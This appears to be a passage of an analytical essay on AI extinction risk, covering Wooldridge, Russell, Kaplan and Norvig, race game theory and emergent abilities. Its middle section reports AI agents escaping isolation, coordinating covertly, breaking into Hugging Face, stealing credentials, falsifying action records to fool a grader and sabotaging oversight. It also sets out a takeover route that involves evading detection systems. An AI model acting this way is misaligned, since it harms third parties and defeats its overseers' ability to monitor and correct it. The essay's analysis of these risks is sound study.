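If people would find the takeover story gripping whether or not it were true, its popularity is poor evidence for it. But popular stories can also describe real dangers, as stories about plagues did for centuries. Wooldridge therefore needs his other premises to show that a takeover is unlikely. He also needs a separate answer to the calculation he described, because it doesn't depend on the story's appeal.

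The political writer Yascha Mounk mentions a speculative argument that AI systems, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing, might pick up ideas from fiction in which machines take over. In that case, the stories would make the danger slightly more real. Mounk moves on from the argument quickly.

### The Hugging Face incident

Wooldridge made all the remarks quoted above before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in is the best available test of his premises.

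OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It ran them as agents that were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents instead found a way to leave messages for each other inside the company's infrastructure, got onto the internet and attacked outside systems. At Hugging Face they obtained a limited amount of private data and some credentials. They then went deeper into OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, eleven days after the agents set up their message board.

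The numbers come from an outside investigation by two staff members of METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched took no part. But of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly joined. Their written reasoning showed that they recognized the attack as outside their assigned tasks.

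The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, used data the company provided and delegated much of the reading to AI programs, which they describe as often unreliable. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July.

The purpose of the attack was trivial. Some of the test's tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents working on them looked for ways to cheat. They soon found how to produce the correct answers, but they reasoned as if the automatic grader would also check how they had got them. They broke into Hugging Face mainly for clues about the grader. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores. Fortune (2026) had already quoted a Hugging Face employee as saying that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things".

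This is the same problem as the dust-dumping vacuum cleaner, but in a far more capable system. It also provides some evidence for Russell's argument about resources. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and started collecting access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group.

This incident shows that Wooldridge was wrong to be confident that the workings of a language model rule out escape, at least for agents. The agents got out of the place where their makers had put them without a singularity or superintelligence, and we can say so without settling whether they had minds. The incident does less to weaken his doubts about extinction. Nobody died, and OpenAI began stopping the runs once it noticed what was happening. The investigators had agreed not to examine whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances,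 so their report is no evidence either way on that.

### Kaplan's reading

Since the incident, Jerry Kaplan has gone further than Wooldridge. In 1979 he earned one of the first doctorates in AI. He has founded several Silicon Valley companies and teaches at Stanford. He wrote *Artificial Intelligence: What Everyone Needs to Know* and other introductory books for general readers, though none is a standard textbook like AIMA.

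In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), an interview published on 8 October, Kaplan dismissed as "complete and absolute nonsense" the fear that machines will come alive, realize that people are exploiting them and wipe humanity out. He was a little more cautious with Mounk, saying he couldn't categorically exclude extinction by AI, but he compared it to the possibility of aliens landing tomorrow. He does think AI products can do a lot of damage, and he distinguishes agents from chatbots, which he compares to a dog that can bark but not bite.

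The comparison with aliens is poor. People have a long record of aliens not landing, and no company is spending money to bring them here. Highly capable AI has no comparable record, and many companies are trying to build it.

Wooldridge told Mounk that OpenAI had switched off its own safety controls before the test that led to the Hugging Face incident. That was a sensible way to see what would happen without them, but it made an incident more likely. He rejects the claim that agents "broke out" and blames "incompetence and negligence" in the design of the test environment. In his view, the thousand agents weren't a horde, because they were one program running many times in parallel.

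OpenAI's findings support much of this. It ran the models under reduced safeguards. In a later evaluation, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. The company also believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Some of its staff had seen unauthorized messages and internet access in late May, but the people who handled the first security incident in July didn't realize these were significant.

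Still, removing a safeguard explains why nothing stopped the agents, but not why they intruded on another company's systems. OpenAI traced part of that behavior to training, where unauthorized communication between agents had become more common as one run went on. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the company considered the incident a failure of alignment, meaning whether a system does what its makers intend, as much as of security.

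Kaplan's "one program" roughly describes the main culprit, an internal research model, but at least one other model took part. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol repeated one of the attacks and copied some private data into a public dataset. It also isn't obvious that copies of a program are more reassuring than a thousand burglars with different characters, who might betray one another, since the copies may all have the same flaw. The copies here did vary somewhat. A few agents refused to take part, and some took destructive action to prevent the transfer of private data. But the investigators judged that the group reached several milestones its members probably couldn't have reached alone.

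Kaplan also objects to describing programs as if they had intentions. The incident can be described without them. Processes that OpenAI had meant to isolate began passing text to each other, and their combined output got into Hugging Face's servers. This account is less dramatic, but it doesn't change what Hugging Face had to clean up.

Finally, his complaint about negligence is less reassuring than he seems to think. If a leading company can run a dangerous test this carelessly, a forecast of safety can't rely on companies being careful. OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including ones anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon.

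### From a break-in to a takeover

Kaplan is right that a large gap remains between a break-in and everyone's death. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, tries to fill part of it in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), which gives her personal opinion and not METR's. She describes a route that begins inside an AI company.

Agents first set up a hidden operation on the company's computers. They recruit newer, more capable models and interfere with the systems meant to detect them. Meanwhile the company hands more and more of its work to AI, until the hidden group controls both the business and the design of future models. If governments and armies have come to depend on those models by then, the group could seize power over them too. Cotra expects that leading agents will probably be able to carry out the first step within six months. Comparing the July incident with the cheating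 known half a year earlier, she says it "feels like it's more than 50%" of the way to a takeover.

That percentage expresses her alarm and isn't a measurement, because nobody knows how long the route is. But it is the kind of route Wooldridge asked for, because each step is specific enough to argue about and none requires unknown physics. The early steps now look fairly credible. In July agents cooperated in large numbers, and about 7 per cent of those in the investigators' sample falsified parts of their own action records, apparently as small tests of a way to fool the grader.

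The later steps are much less certain. The agents would have to keep a shared aim across several generations of models, and the July group often undermined its own efforts. The company's staff would also have to miss the operation for months, after an incident that has made everyone look for one. The last step is the vaguest. A commenter on the post listed ways machines might finally overpower people, from biological weapons to a robot coup, and thought most of them would be unavailable in the next six months. Even a complete takeover needn't mean extinction, so someone who expects everyone to die has to explain why the machines would kill people after taking control.

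After the incident, Russell told ERR Novaator that the way agents have stolen information so far is like children robbing a bank. He thinks agents will eventually learn to hide their tracks. He also warned that nobody can simply unplug a clever system, and wants a cryptographic stop code that a system can't crack, disable or escape by copying itself. In 2020 he had been hopeful because he expected people to get early warnings and act on them. OpenAI did call July's events a "warning shot", paused some of its training and tightened its controls. Cotra fears that the next group of agents will hide so well that there will be no second warning.

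## What does Wooldridge fear instead?

According to Realtid's account of his May 2026 interview with the Guardian, Wooldridge thinks the trouble with AI comes from the people who build it, finance it and compete to launch the next breakthrough. The harms he describes could happen without further scientific advances. An employer can already buy intrusive software, and a company can release a product before it finishes testing it.

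He hasn't always regarded these harms as urgent. In 2023 he was losing sleep over climate change, populist politics and Ukraine, not AI, according to Fox News, but by early 2026 he was predicting an AI disaster.

### Bosses and propaganda

In August 2023 Wooldridge described an AI system that monitors every email a worker sends, gives continual feedback and perhaps decides who gets fired. Cape Towner (2023) called this a boss from hell. Wooldridge said prototypes already existed and that he found them "very, very disturbing".

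Gig workers were the first to be managed this way. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Current AI Challenges to the Future(s) of Work* quotes Tom Slee, who called customer-rating systems "the boss from hell" because they can dismiss a worker on a whim, with no appeal. Recruiters then adopted automated CV screening, skills tests and interviews. During the pandemic, more employers began using software to manage staff who were working from home.

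Even a simple program that counts emails answered per hour can do this damage if an employer lets it choose whom to dismiss. It also has the same fault as Russell and Norvig's vacuum cleaner. Staff who know how the program scores them will send quick, useless replies, and it will rate them above a colleague who spends the morning solving one customer's problem. An employer can limit the harm by having a person review each dismissal, which is much simpler than controlling a superintelligence.

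Wooldridge's other worry in 2023 was tailored disinformation. A program could read your social media feed, work out your political leanings and send you false stories designed to change your vote. Writing a separate message for every voter used to cost too much, but language models make it cheap.

He advised users to be sceptical and companies to be transparent. Scepticism is a weak defence here, because if only one person sees a story, nobody better informed is likely to correct it. Readers who learn to distrust everything will also distrust accurate reporting.

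### The Hindenburg

Wooldridge gave his Faraday lecture at the Royal Society on 18 February 2026. The abstract in the Royal Society's *Michael Faraday Prize Lecture* (2026) says that systems like ChatGPT can't tell what is true, have no sense of the limits of their knowledge and are "comically suggestible". Hertford College's *Professor Michael Wooldridge delivers Faraday Prize Lecture at Royal Society* (2026) reports that he contrasted such systems with what he calls algorithmic intelligence, in which a computer works out a precise, reliable answer to a well-defined problem. Unlike a route planner, a language model doesn't work this way, and its wrong answers can sound as confident as its right ones.

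Wooldridge told the audience that the talk was not a critique of AI. He was blunter in a Guardian interview that month, when he compared AI to the Hindenburg, a German passenger airship that caught fire while landing in New Jersey in 1937. Film of the fire went around the world. Landymore, in *Oxford Researcher Warns That AI Is Heading for a Hindenburg-Style Disaster*, quotes him as saying that the airship "was a dead technology from that point on" and that AI runs a real risk of a similar moment. He called it the classic technology scenario, in which a very promising technology has been tested less than one would like and the commercial pressure is "unbearable".

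His examples include a deadly software update for self-driving cars and an AI decision that brings down a major company. RNZ's *Oxford professor's AI disaster warning* (2026) adds an AI-driven breach of airline systems, and says he predicts that one of these disasters will happen. A faulty car update can be worse than a fire that destroys one airship, because a manufacturer can send the update to every car it has sold.

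Russell describes a larger version of the company collapse. He told ERR Novaator that when people order their AI agents to make money, the agents may steal inside information and trade on it, which could set off a worldwide economic crash.

According to Landymore, though, Wooldridge worries most about the chatbots people already use. Companies give them human-like personalities and make them flatter users so that people keep talking. They may encourage a user's delusions, and Landymore links such episodes to stalking, suicide and murder. He also cites OpenAI's admission that more than half a million people a week have ChatGPT conversations that show signs of psychosis. The figure doesn't show how many of these people ChatGPT made ill, since some would have had psychosis anyway. Wooldridge would prefer a machine more like the computer in *Star Trek*, which says in a robotic voice that it has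 "insufficient data" to answer.

The Hindenburg comparison may exaggerate how easily people could abandon AI. Travellers who gave up on airships soon had aeroplanes, but it isn't clear what would replace AI. AI is also many products, so after a deadly software update to self-driving cars, people might refuse to ride in them but still want a program to check their X-rays.

### The race as a game

Wooldridge describes the competition between AI companies as a *prisoner's dilemma*. In this game, each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but if both act selfishly, they end up worse off than if they had cooperated. One of the examples in his book *Life Lessons from Game Theory* (2026) is overfishing in the Atlantic, where each boat gains by catching more but together the boats deplete the fish.

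Suppose companies A and B each have a new model ready. Each can test it for a year or release it now. The table gives illustrative scores for how much each company likes each outcome, with A's score first.

| | B tests | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A releases** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B tests, A scores 6 by testing and 8 by releasing, because it gets a year with the market to itself. If B releases, A scores 1 by testing, because it loses its customers, and 3 by releasing. A therefore releases either way. B is in the same position, so both release and score 3, when they would both have scored 6 by testing. This can happen even if both companies understand the risk, so showing them the table won't help.

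If a government took 3 points from any company that released an untested model, releasing one would score 5 against a rival that tests and 0 against one that doesn't. Testing would still score 6 and 1, so each company would test without having to trust the other.

Suppose there is no penalty, but each company values releasing alone at 5 instead of 8. Perhaps its directors fear that an untested model will cause an accident and ruin the industry.

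| | B tests | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **A releases** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

(A fear of accidents would lower the other scores for releasing too, but the argument still works as long as each company would rather race than be the only one waiting.)

This is an *assurance game*. If B tests, A now prefers to test as well, but if B releases, A still prefers to release. Both companies may test or both may race, depending on what they expect of each other. If A thinks B will test with probability p, it compares these averages:

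- Testing: 6p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 5p
- Releasing: 5p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 2p

Testing is better only if p is more than two-thirds. A company can therefore sincerely want a pause and still race because it doesn't trust its rival.

More competitors make this harder. Suppose A has five, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of testing, and just one skipping the tests would leave everyone who waits worse off. The chance that all five test is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, so A releases.

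### Would the companies stop?

Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both said they would stop if everyone else agreed to. In *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Gilman describes a mid-2026 podcast conversation in which Russell called this remarkable and, as far as he knew, unprecedented in the history of capitalism. Gilman says the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma.

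Taken at face value, the two men's statements fit the assurance game better than a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company whose rivals have all stopped does best by carrying on. But the statements don't rule out a prisoner's dilemma, because a company in one would also welcome an enforced agreement, since 6 is better than 3. It would even have a reason to promise to stop without intending to, in the hope that its rivals would stop first.

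Sonja Amadae, a critic of game-theoretic thinking, suggests a better test in a podcast excerpted in StationLM's *What Would It Take to Actually Trust Each Other?*. The test is whether you would cooperate if the other side had already done so, and no AI company has had to answer that yet.

It also matters whether chief executives or their investors make the decision. In The Straits Times' *AI ‘arms race’ risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, Russell says he believes each of the main companies' chief executives wants to disarm but can't do so "unilaterally", because investors would fire them. This fits both tables, where the company that waits alone scores worst. But even if every rival stopped, investors might see a market with no competitors and want their company to continue. A chief executive whose own preferences fit the assurance game could then still be working for a company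 in a prisoner's dilemma.

By September 2026 Amodei was calling for the industry to slow down. NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* reports that Russell was heartened when Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed, and disappointed that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta didn't. In the five-rival example, one holdout is enough to restart the race. Russell also thought slowing down was the wrong goal, comparing it to driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wants companies to have to show that their systems are safe before they can go ahead, as with aeroplanes and medicines.

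Countries may be in the same position as companies. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which cooperation would produce the most growth but each side chooses sabotage. Adding new weapons, repeated play or pre-emptive strikes to the game makes the rivalry worse, but including existential risk in the payoffs could create conditions for cooperation.

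If Root is right that fear of catastrophe can help turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, then Wooldridge would remove one of companies' reasons to hold back by persuading them that a takeover is implausible. Fear of a Hindenburg-style disaster might restrain them instead, but only if each company expects to bear enough of the loss itself.

*How to stop the AI-pocalypse* (2026), a commentary in The Jakarta Post, argues that the United States should seek an agreement with China but needn't race even without one. It points out that atomic bombs were used in war only while America had a monopoly, and that restraint followed once other countries had them. This is one historical case, and the comparison fits deliberate attacks better than loss of control, because an atomic bomb doesn't act on its own and a balance between its owners can be enough to prevent its use.

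### The Hindenburg and Chernobyl

Russell's preferred comparison is the 1986 accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power station. In February 2026 he told NDTV that only a disaster on that scale would make world leaders act on AI safety. In the conversation with Gilman, he attributed the idea to the head of an AI company, whom he wouldn't name. This person thought that governments wouldn't step in before a "Chernobyl-scale disaster" and considered that the best case, because the alternative was something larger and irreversible. Outsiders can't check the remark, and it suits Russell's argument. *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) reports a similar warning from Geoffrey Hinton, another prominent AI researcher, in November 2026.

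Asked what an AI Chernobyl might look like, Russell described a cyberattack that cuts off a country's electricity or freezes its financial system for weeks. Many of the dead would be people who depend on hospitals or deliveries of medicine. He also mentioned an engineered pathogen, which for now would require human help. By his figures, Chernobyl killed around 4,000 people and cost a trillion dollars in today's money, while COVID killed 20 million people and cost 16 trillion dollars.

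Wooldridge and Russell both expect competing companies to run unsafe systems until one causes a disaster. Wooldridge's comparison is the Hindenburg, which killed 36 people, but the two men differ more over the aftermath than the death toll. Wooldridge fears that the public will give up on AI, including the uses he values, such as better medical diagnoses and more efficient energy systems. Russell sees hope in public alarm because it might force governments to regulate. His worst case is a disaster that leaves nobody able to respond.

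Governments may sometimes act before a disaster. Gilman reports that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models three days after their release, because tests had shown alarming cyberattack abilities. AInauten's *Will it take a ‘Chernobyl-scale disaster’ for us to regulate AI?*, a summary of an article by Russell, describes the measure as export controls. Anthropic took the models offline because the rule also covered its foreign staff. Officials acted before anyone had died, but they lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later, so the episode is better evidence that a government can act quickly than that it will keep a rule in place.

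Public trust has also survived at least one serious incident. Four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Kennedy was writing about the new investors in Anthropic's stock-market offering. This is only a mild test of Wooldridge's prediction, since nobody died and the public saw nothing like the Hindenburg fire.

### What extinction would require

People who fear extinction have to explain why companies would build something that might kill their own staff and customers. Wooldridge's prisoner's dilemma explains this well. A company can understand the danger and wish everyone would stop, but carry on anyway because it would lose the market if it stopped alone, and the world wouldn't be much safer. If he is right, we can't count on sensible engineers to slow down when the work becomes dangerous.

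But a race only makes accidents more likely, and how bad they can get depends on the technology. Reckless competition between airship companies could not have endangered the whole human race. An argument for extinction risk therefore also has to show that companies are racing towards a system that could permanently escape control, and that everyone would die as a result. Russell adds this premise when he speaks of "AI systems themselves taking control and human civilisation being collateral damage".

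Wooldridge can consistently accept that companies are racing and reject that premise, because he doubts that today's methods lead to AGI. His reassurance depends heavily on his being right about what the technology can do. If he is wrong, his own account of the race gives little reason to expect companies to hold back.

Wooldridge's and Russell's fears support some of the same precautions. Wooldridge complains of inadequate testing, and Russell wants a company to prove that its system is safe before releasing it. Russell's rule could stop a lethal software update for cars. It would do less to prevent a takeover that began inside an AI company, because a dangerous system might escape before anyone applied to release it. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during a test.

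## What does Norvig mean by saying general intelligence is already here?

Wooldridge sees no clear path from today's models to AGI, which is a large part of why he doesn't fear a takeover. Norvig thinks AGI has already arrived, and he isn't very frightened either. They mean different things by the term. Wooldridge means a machine that can think like a person, while Norvig means one that can attempt tasks nobody built it for, even if it does some of them badly.

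Norvig made this claim in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, an article he wrote with Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, published in Noema magazine in October 2023. They expected that, decades later, people would look back on that year's chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Google's Bard, as the first true examples of AGI. They conceded that these chatbots invented court cases, repeated biases from their training data and got simple sums wrong.

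### ENIAC and ChatGPT

They compare the chatbots to ENIAC, a computer completed in 1945. A programmer could make ENIAC carry out instructions in order, repeat them, or choose between them depending on an earlier result. Its predecessors, such as the Differential Analyzer, couldn't do this. ENIAC was slow and unreliable. Later computers were faster and had more memory, but they weren't any more general. In a later interview, Info-Tech Research Group's *AGI Is Here*, Norvig said that a machine with those kinds of instruction, and a memory it can read and write, is "100% general".

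Early AI programs were more like the Differential Analyzer. IBM's Deep Blue only played chess, and MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, only dealt with bacterial infections. Even a system trained on several tasks could do only the ones its engineers had thought of and prepared data for. Large language models learn to continue text, but they can do many things their inventors hadn't planned.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig describe five kinds of generality. The models can discuss any topic that people have written about online. They can do many tasks, such as summarizing a report or answering a customer's complaint. They can work with pictures and sound as well as text, and in principle with signals from a robot's sensors. They can converse in dozens of languages. A user can also teach them a new task just by describing it or giving a few examples.

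This last ability, *in-context learning*, matters most to the argument. In one of the essay's examples, a user explains that "equiantonyms" are pairs of opposites with the same number of letters and asks for some. A good answer would be "love" and "hate". The model doesn't need retraining, because the definition in the user's message affects what the model writes next. So the model can attempt any task a user can describe, whereas older systems could attempt only the tasks in their training data.

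The ENIAC comparison has a weakness. ENIAC's generality is a mathematical fact, since with enough time and memory it could run any program a modern computer can, whereas a language model can be given any task but may still fail at some, no matter how long it runs. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig therefore also have to claim that the models are competent at "pretty much any information task" humans can do, as long as the task can be put into words and the results measured. Their critics immediately attacked this claim about performance.

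### Reluctance

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig ask why most commentators won't admit that AGI has arrived, and they suggest four reasons.

Norvig and his co-author, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, sympathize with scepticism about tests of AI models. Somebody who passes a law exam can usually do related legal work, but developers may have tuned a model so closely to the exam that it can do little else. They also warn against mistaking fluent writing for intelligence.

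They have less patience with people committed to a rival theory, usually the theory that intelligence requires explicit symbols and rules of logic. If such a critic predicts that neural networks will fail at something, a good test can settle the matter. But they think a critic who says a system isn't intelligent because it was built the wrong way, whatever tests it passes, should propose a better test.

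Norvig and his co-author, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, suspect some critics of wanting to reserve some special quality for humans, or at least for living things. They reply that intelligence and consciousness are separate questions. Nobody knows how to measure consciousness in a machine, and knowing whether a system is conscious wouldn't change how well it does its work.

The fourth reason is economic. Norvig and his coauthor think some people deny that AI is intelligent because they feel threatened by it, at a time when the gains from technology go mostly to the rich. They say these people confuse what AGI is with what it ought to be.

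Agüera y Arcas and Norvig end the essay by asking who benefits, who is harmed, and how to increase the benefits and reduce the harms fairly. They call these questions "pressing" and want people to discuss them instead of denying that AGI exists. The passage doesn't mention extinction, though reducing harms could include preventing it, and Norvig had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction five months earlier. Here they rank the questions above an argument about a definition, but they don't rank present harms above extinction risk.

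### The first objections

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis replied within about a week. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus (2023) accused Agüera y Arcas and Norvig of "epic" goalpost-shifting. People who helped coin the term AGI had expected such a system to be reliable, and one of them, Shane Legg of DeepMind, agreed that the essay had lowered the standard. Marcus and Davis pointed out that the models couldn't reliably count, multiply five-digit numbers or follow the rules of chess. They also denied that having many unplanned uses makes something intelligent. Their example was the World Wide Web, which began as a way to share scientific papers and later became a place to shop, though nobody considers it AGI.

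The web isn't a very good example, because somebody had to build each online shop, whereas a user who wants an equiantonym only has to ask. But Marcus and Davis are right that the standard has changed. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig rely on the "everyday meanings" of "general" and "intelligence", which leave out the reliability that the older definition required.

Bender and Hanna (2023) went further in *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a podcast episode recorded on 23 October. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna is director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute. They pointed out that the essay's question about reluctance assumes AGI exists, and that none of its four suggested reasons is that the claim is false. This is a serious fault in the essay, because people's motives for rejecting a claim don't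 show whether it's true.

Bender also argued that answering questions, summarizing and explaining are all one task, continuing a string of text, and that the people who read the output supply the meaning. This argument applies better to the chatbots of 2023 than to agents, because other programs carry out an agent's commands whether or not anybody reads them.

Bender and Hanna don't think any test could prove generality, since nobody can test a machine on everything. They put the burden of proof on whoever claims to have built AGI. Hanna answered the essay's closing questions by saying that people shouldn't build AGI at all.

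### A stronger claim in Nature

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks reached a similar conclusion in a Nature commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*. The four work in philosophy, linguistics and computer science. According to Johnson's report on the commentary for the University of California, they require general intelligence to have both breadth (ability in many fields) and depth (strong performance within them).

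They sort the evidence into three levels. A system reaches the lowest by holding an adequate conversation, and the middle one by doing expert work, such as winning gold at an olympiad or solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary discoveries. They judge that current models have reached the lower two. They don't require the highest level for general intelligence, because very few people reach it, nor do they require a body, a humanlike brain or freedom from error.

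Chen and his coauthors set a higher standard of evidence than Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, so a reader could accept Chen's claim about the models of 2026 and still think the 2023 essay was wrong about the models of its time. Both groups distinguish AGI from superintelligence.

Philosophers discussed the commentary under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Tim Maudlin objected that a big enough table of questions and answers could respond as well as a person without being intelligent, so good answers aren't enough to show intelligence. Will Conner thought a generally intelligent system might have to form its own goals. Chen and his coauthors had already rejected this requirement by comparing the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which was useful even though it spoke only when asked a question.

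Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus return to the complaint about reliability in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. In a study they describe, people and language models rated the trustworthiness of news sources. Their final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, the people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident verdicts. They also note that language models have produced correct proofs for some open problems in mathematics. They consider this less impressive than it sounds, but the proofs make the 2023 complaint about multiplication look dated.

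Some of these objections matter more than others to somebody worried about extinction. If an engineer connected Maudlin's table to the controls of a power station, it could do as much damage as a thinking machine that gave the same commands. Reliability matters far more. An unreliable system would struggle to carry out a long, secret plan, but would be more likely to cause a blunder such as a mistaken missile launch. As for goals, OpenAI's agents needed somebody to start them in July 2026, but still did things well outside their assigned tasks.

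### Why Norvig lost interest in AGI

In the Info-Tech Research Group interview, Norvig said he doesn't really like the term AGI, because it has no clear definition and everybody understands it differently. He doesn't expect a moment when people agree it has arrived. He said people would have been astonished to go in one day from driving to the library to carrying the world's information in their pockets, but it happened gradually, so they got used to it. Similarly, he thinks anybody who saw today's chatbots in 1990 would have said AGI was here.

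He would rather ask how to make the systems better, safer and more reliable, and what else they can do. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) makes a similar case about the whole field. It recommends that researchers pursue more specific and more varied goals and let more people help choose them. If the field must have a unifying goal, the paper suggests that it be to support and benefit human beings.

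This is sensible advice for an engineer, who can test whether a self-driving car brakes in time but can't do much with an instruction to build AGI. The advice doesn't remove the danger that Russell describes, since a company that never uses the term could still build a system it can't control.

Like Wooldridge, Norvig doesn't believe in a runaway machine. He rejects a "hard takeoff", in which one team's model improves so quickly that it leaves everybody else behind, and he points out that the leading groups have stayed roughly level so far. That is some evidence that no single company will pull away, but not that progress will be slow, because all the groups may be improving quickly.

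### Five-digit sums

One argument in the essay bears directly on catastrophe. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) had defined an ability as *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They said that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. If dangerous abilities appear in the same way, a company might train a model only somewhat larger than its last one and discover that it can do something dangerous that nobody had prepared for.

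Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offer a less alarming explanation, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig adopt it. Suppose a test consists of sums with five-digit answers, and a model earns a point only if every digit is right. If the model gets each digit right with probability p, and the digits are independent, its chance of earning the point is

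A = p⁵

The table shows five imaginary models, from the smallest to the largest.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of digits right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0.03% |
| 40% | 2 | 1% |
| 60% | 3 | 8% |
| 80% | 4 | 33% |
| 100% | 5 | 100% |

Each model gets one more digit right than the model before it, so progress is steady. But a researcher who counts only complete answers will think the first two models can't add, then see the score jump by 67 points at the last step. A short test makes this worse, because the smallest model gets only one answer in 3,125 completely right and will almost certainly score zero on a hundred questions.

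One reason to expect the chance of getting a digit right to rise smoothly is that a language model's *loss* tends to fall along a smooth curve as the model gets larger. Researchers train models to reduce loss, which is low when a model gives a high probability to the correct next piece of text. A single digit is right with probability p = e^(−loss), so all five are right with probability e^(−5 × loss). Halving the loss from 0.8 to 0.4 raises the chance of getting all five right from about 2 per cent to about 14 per cent, and halving it again raises it to 37 per cent.

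The digits of a real sum aren't independent, since a mistake in carrying can make the next digit wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is false, but found that the formula roughly matched what real models did. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3 family to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. When they counted only completely correct answers, the ability to produce four or five correct digits seemed to appear suddenly in the largest models. When they instead measured how far each answer was from the correct one, the same answers showed gradual improvement. After they added more questions, they found that even the small models got complete answers right more often than chance.

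They also looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that others had identified there appeared under just two scoring rules, both of which give either full marks or none. Finally, they made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them more harshly.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig conclude that this "casts doubt" on the idea that superintelligent abilities could emerge suddenly and mysteriously. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, Rylan Schaeffer similarly suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about this possibility.

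### Smooth progress can be fast

The research shows that a score can jump without a jump in ability. But many real tasks also give no credit for partial success, so gradual improvement in an AI agent can still cause a sharp rise in harm. Suppose a cyberattack takes 20 steps and fails if any one of them fails. An agent that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time will succeed in about 1 per cent of its attempts. At 90 per cent per step it will succeed in 12 per cent, and at 99 per cent in 82 per cent.

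Defenders who measured the individual steps could see this coming. The most reassuring thing about the work on emergence is that an apparent surprise may be predictable if you measure the right thing. But you have to know what to measure beforehand. That's easy with sums, since everyone knows that an answer consists of digits, but it would be much harder with an attack that nobody has thought of yet.

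The research also compares models within the same family, so it doesn't show what happens when somebody invents a new method. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig describe a "meaningful discontinuity" between narrow and general AI, although they also say that general intelligence is continuous. Perhaps they mean that abilities grow smoothly as models get larger, but that the move from training on separate tasks to training on enormous amounts of text was a break. Norvig dates the change to about 2022 and told Info-Tech Research Group that nobody had really expected the method to work. If that method surprised him, another new one could too.

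Smooth progress can also be very fast. An ability that doubled every four months would improve smoothly and be 512 times greater after three years. The argument gives no reason to expect a ceiling, either. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig sum up their view as "more is more", which would also be true of a system far beyond human ability.

### Two measures of progress in 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of small, unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover by acting. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, and its paper *ARC-AGI-3* put the best score by a leading model at 0.50 per cent. By 24 July, the Foundation had scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.16 per cent. On 3 September it published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which gives that model 62.7 per cent on its standard setup. Norvig had told Info-Tech that nothing came close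 to an agent that could learn a business's many exceptions by acting in the world. The games test a small version of that skill, though they are far simpler than a business.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single index. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 on it in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year. That is close to the 14 that Epoch calculates for the period since September 2024.

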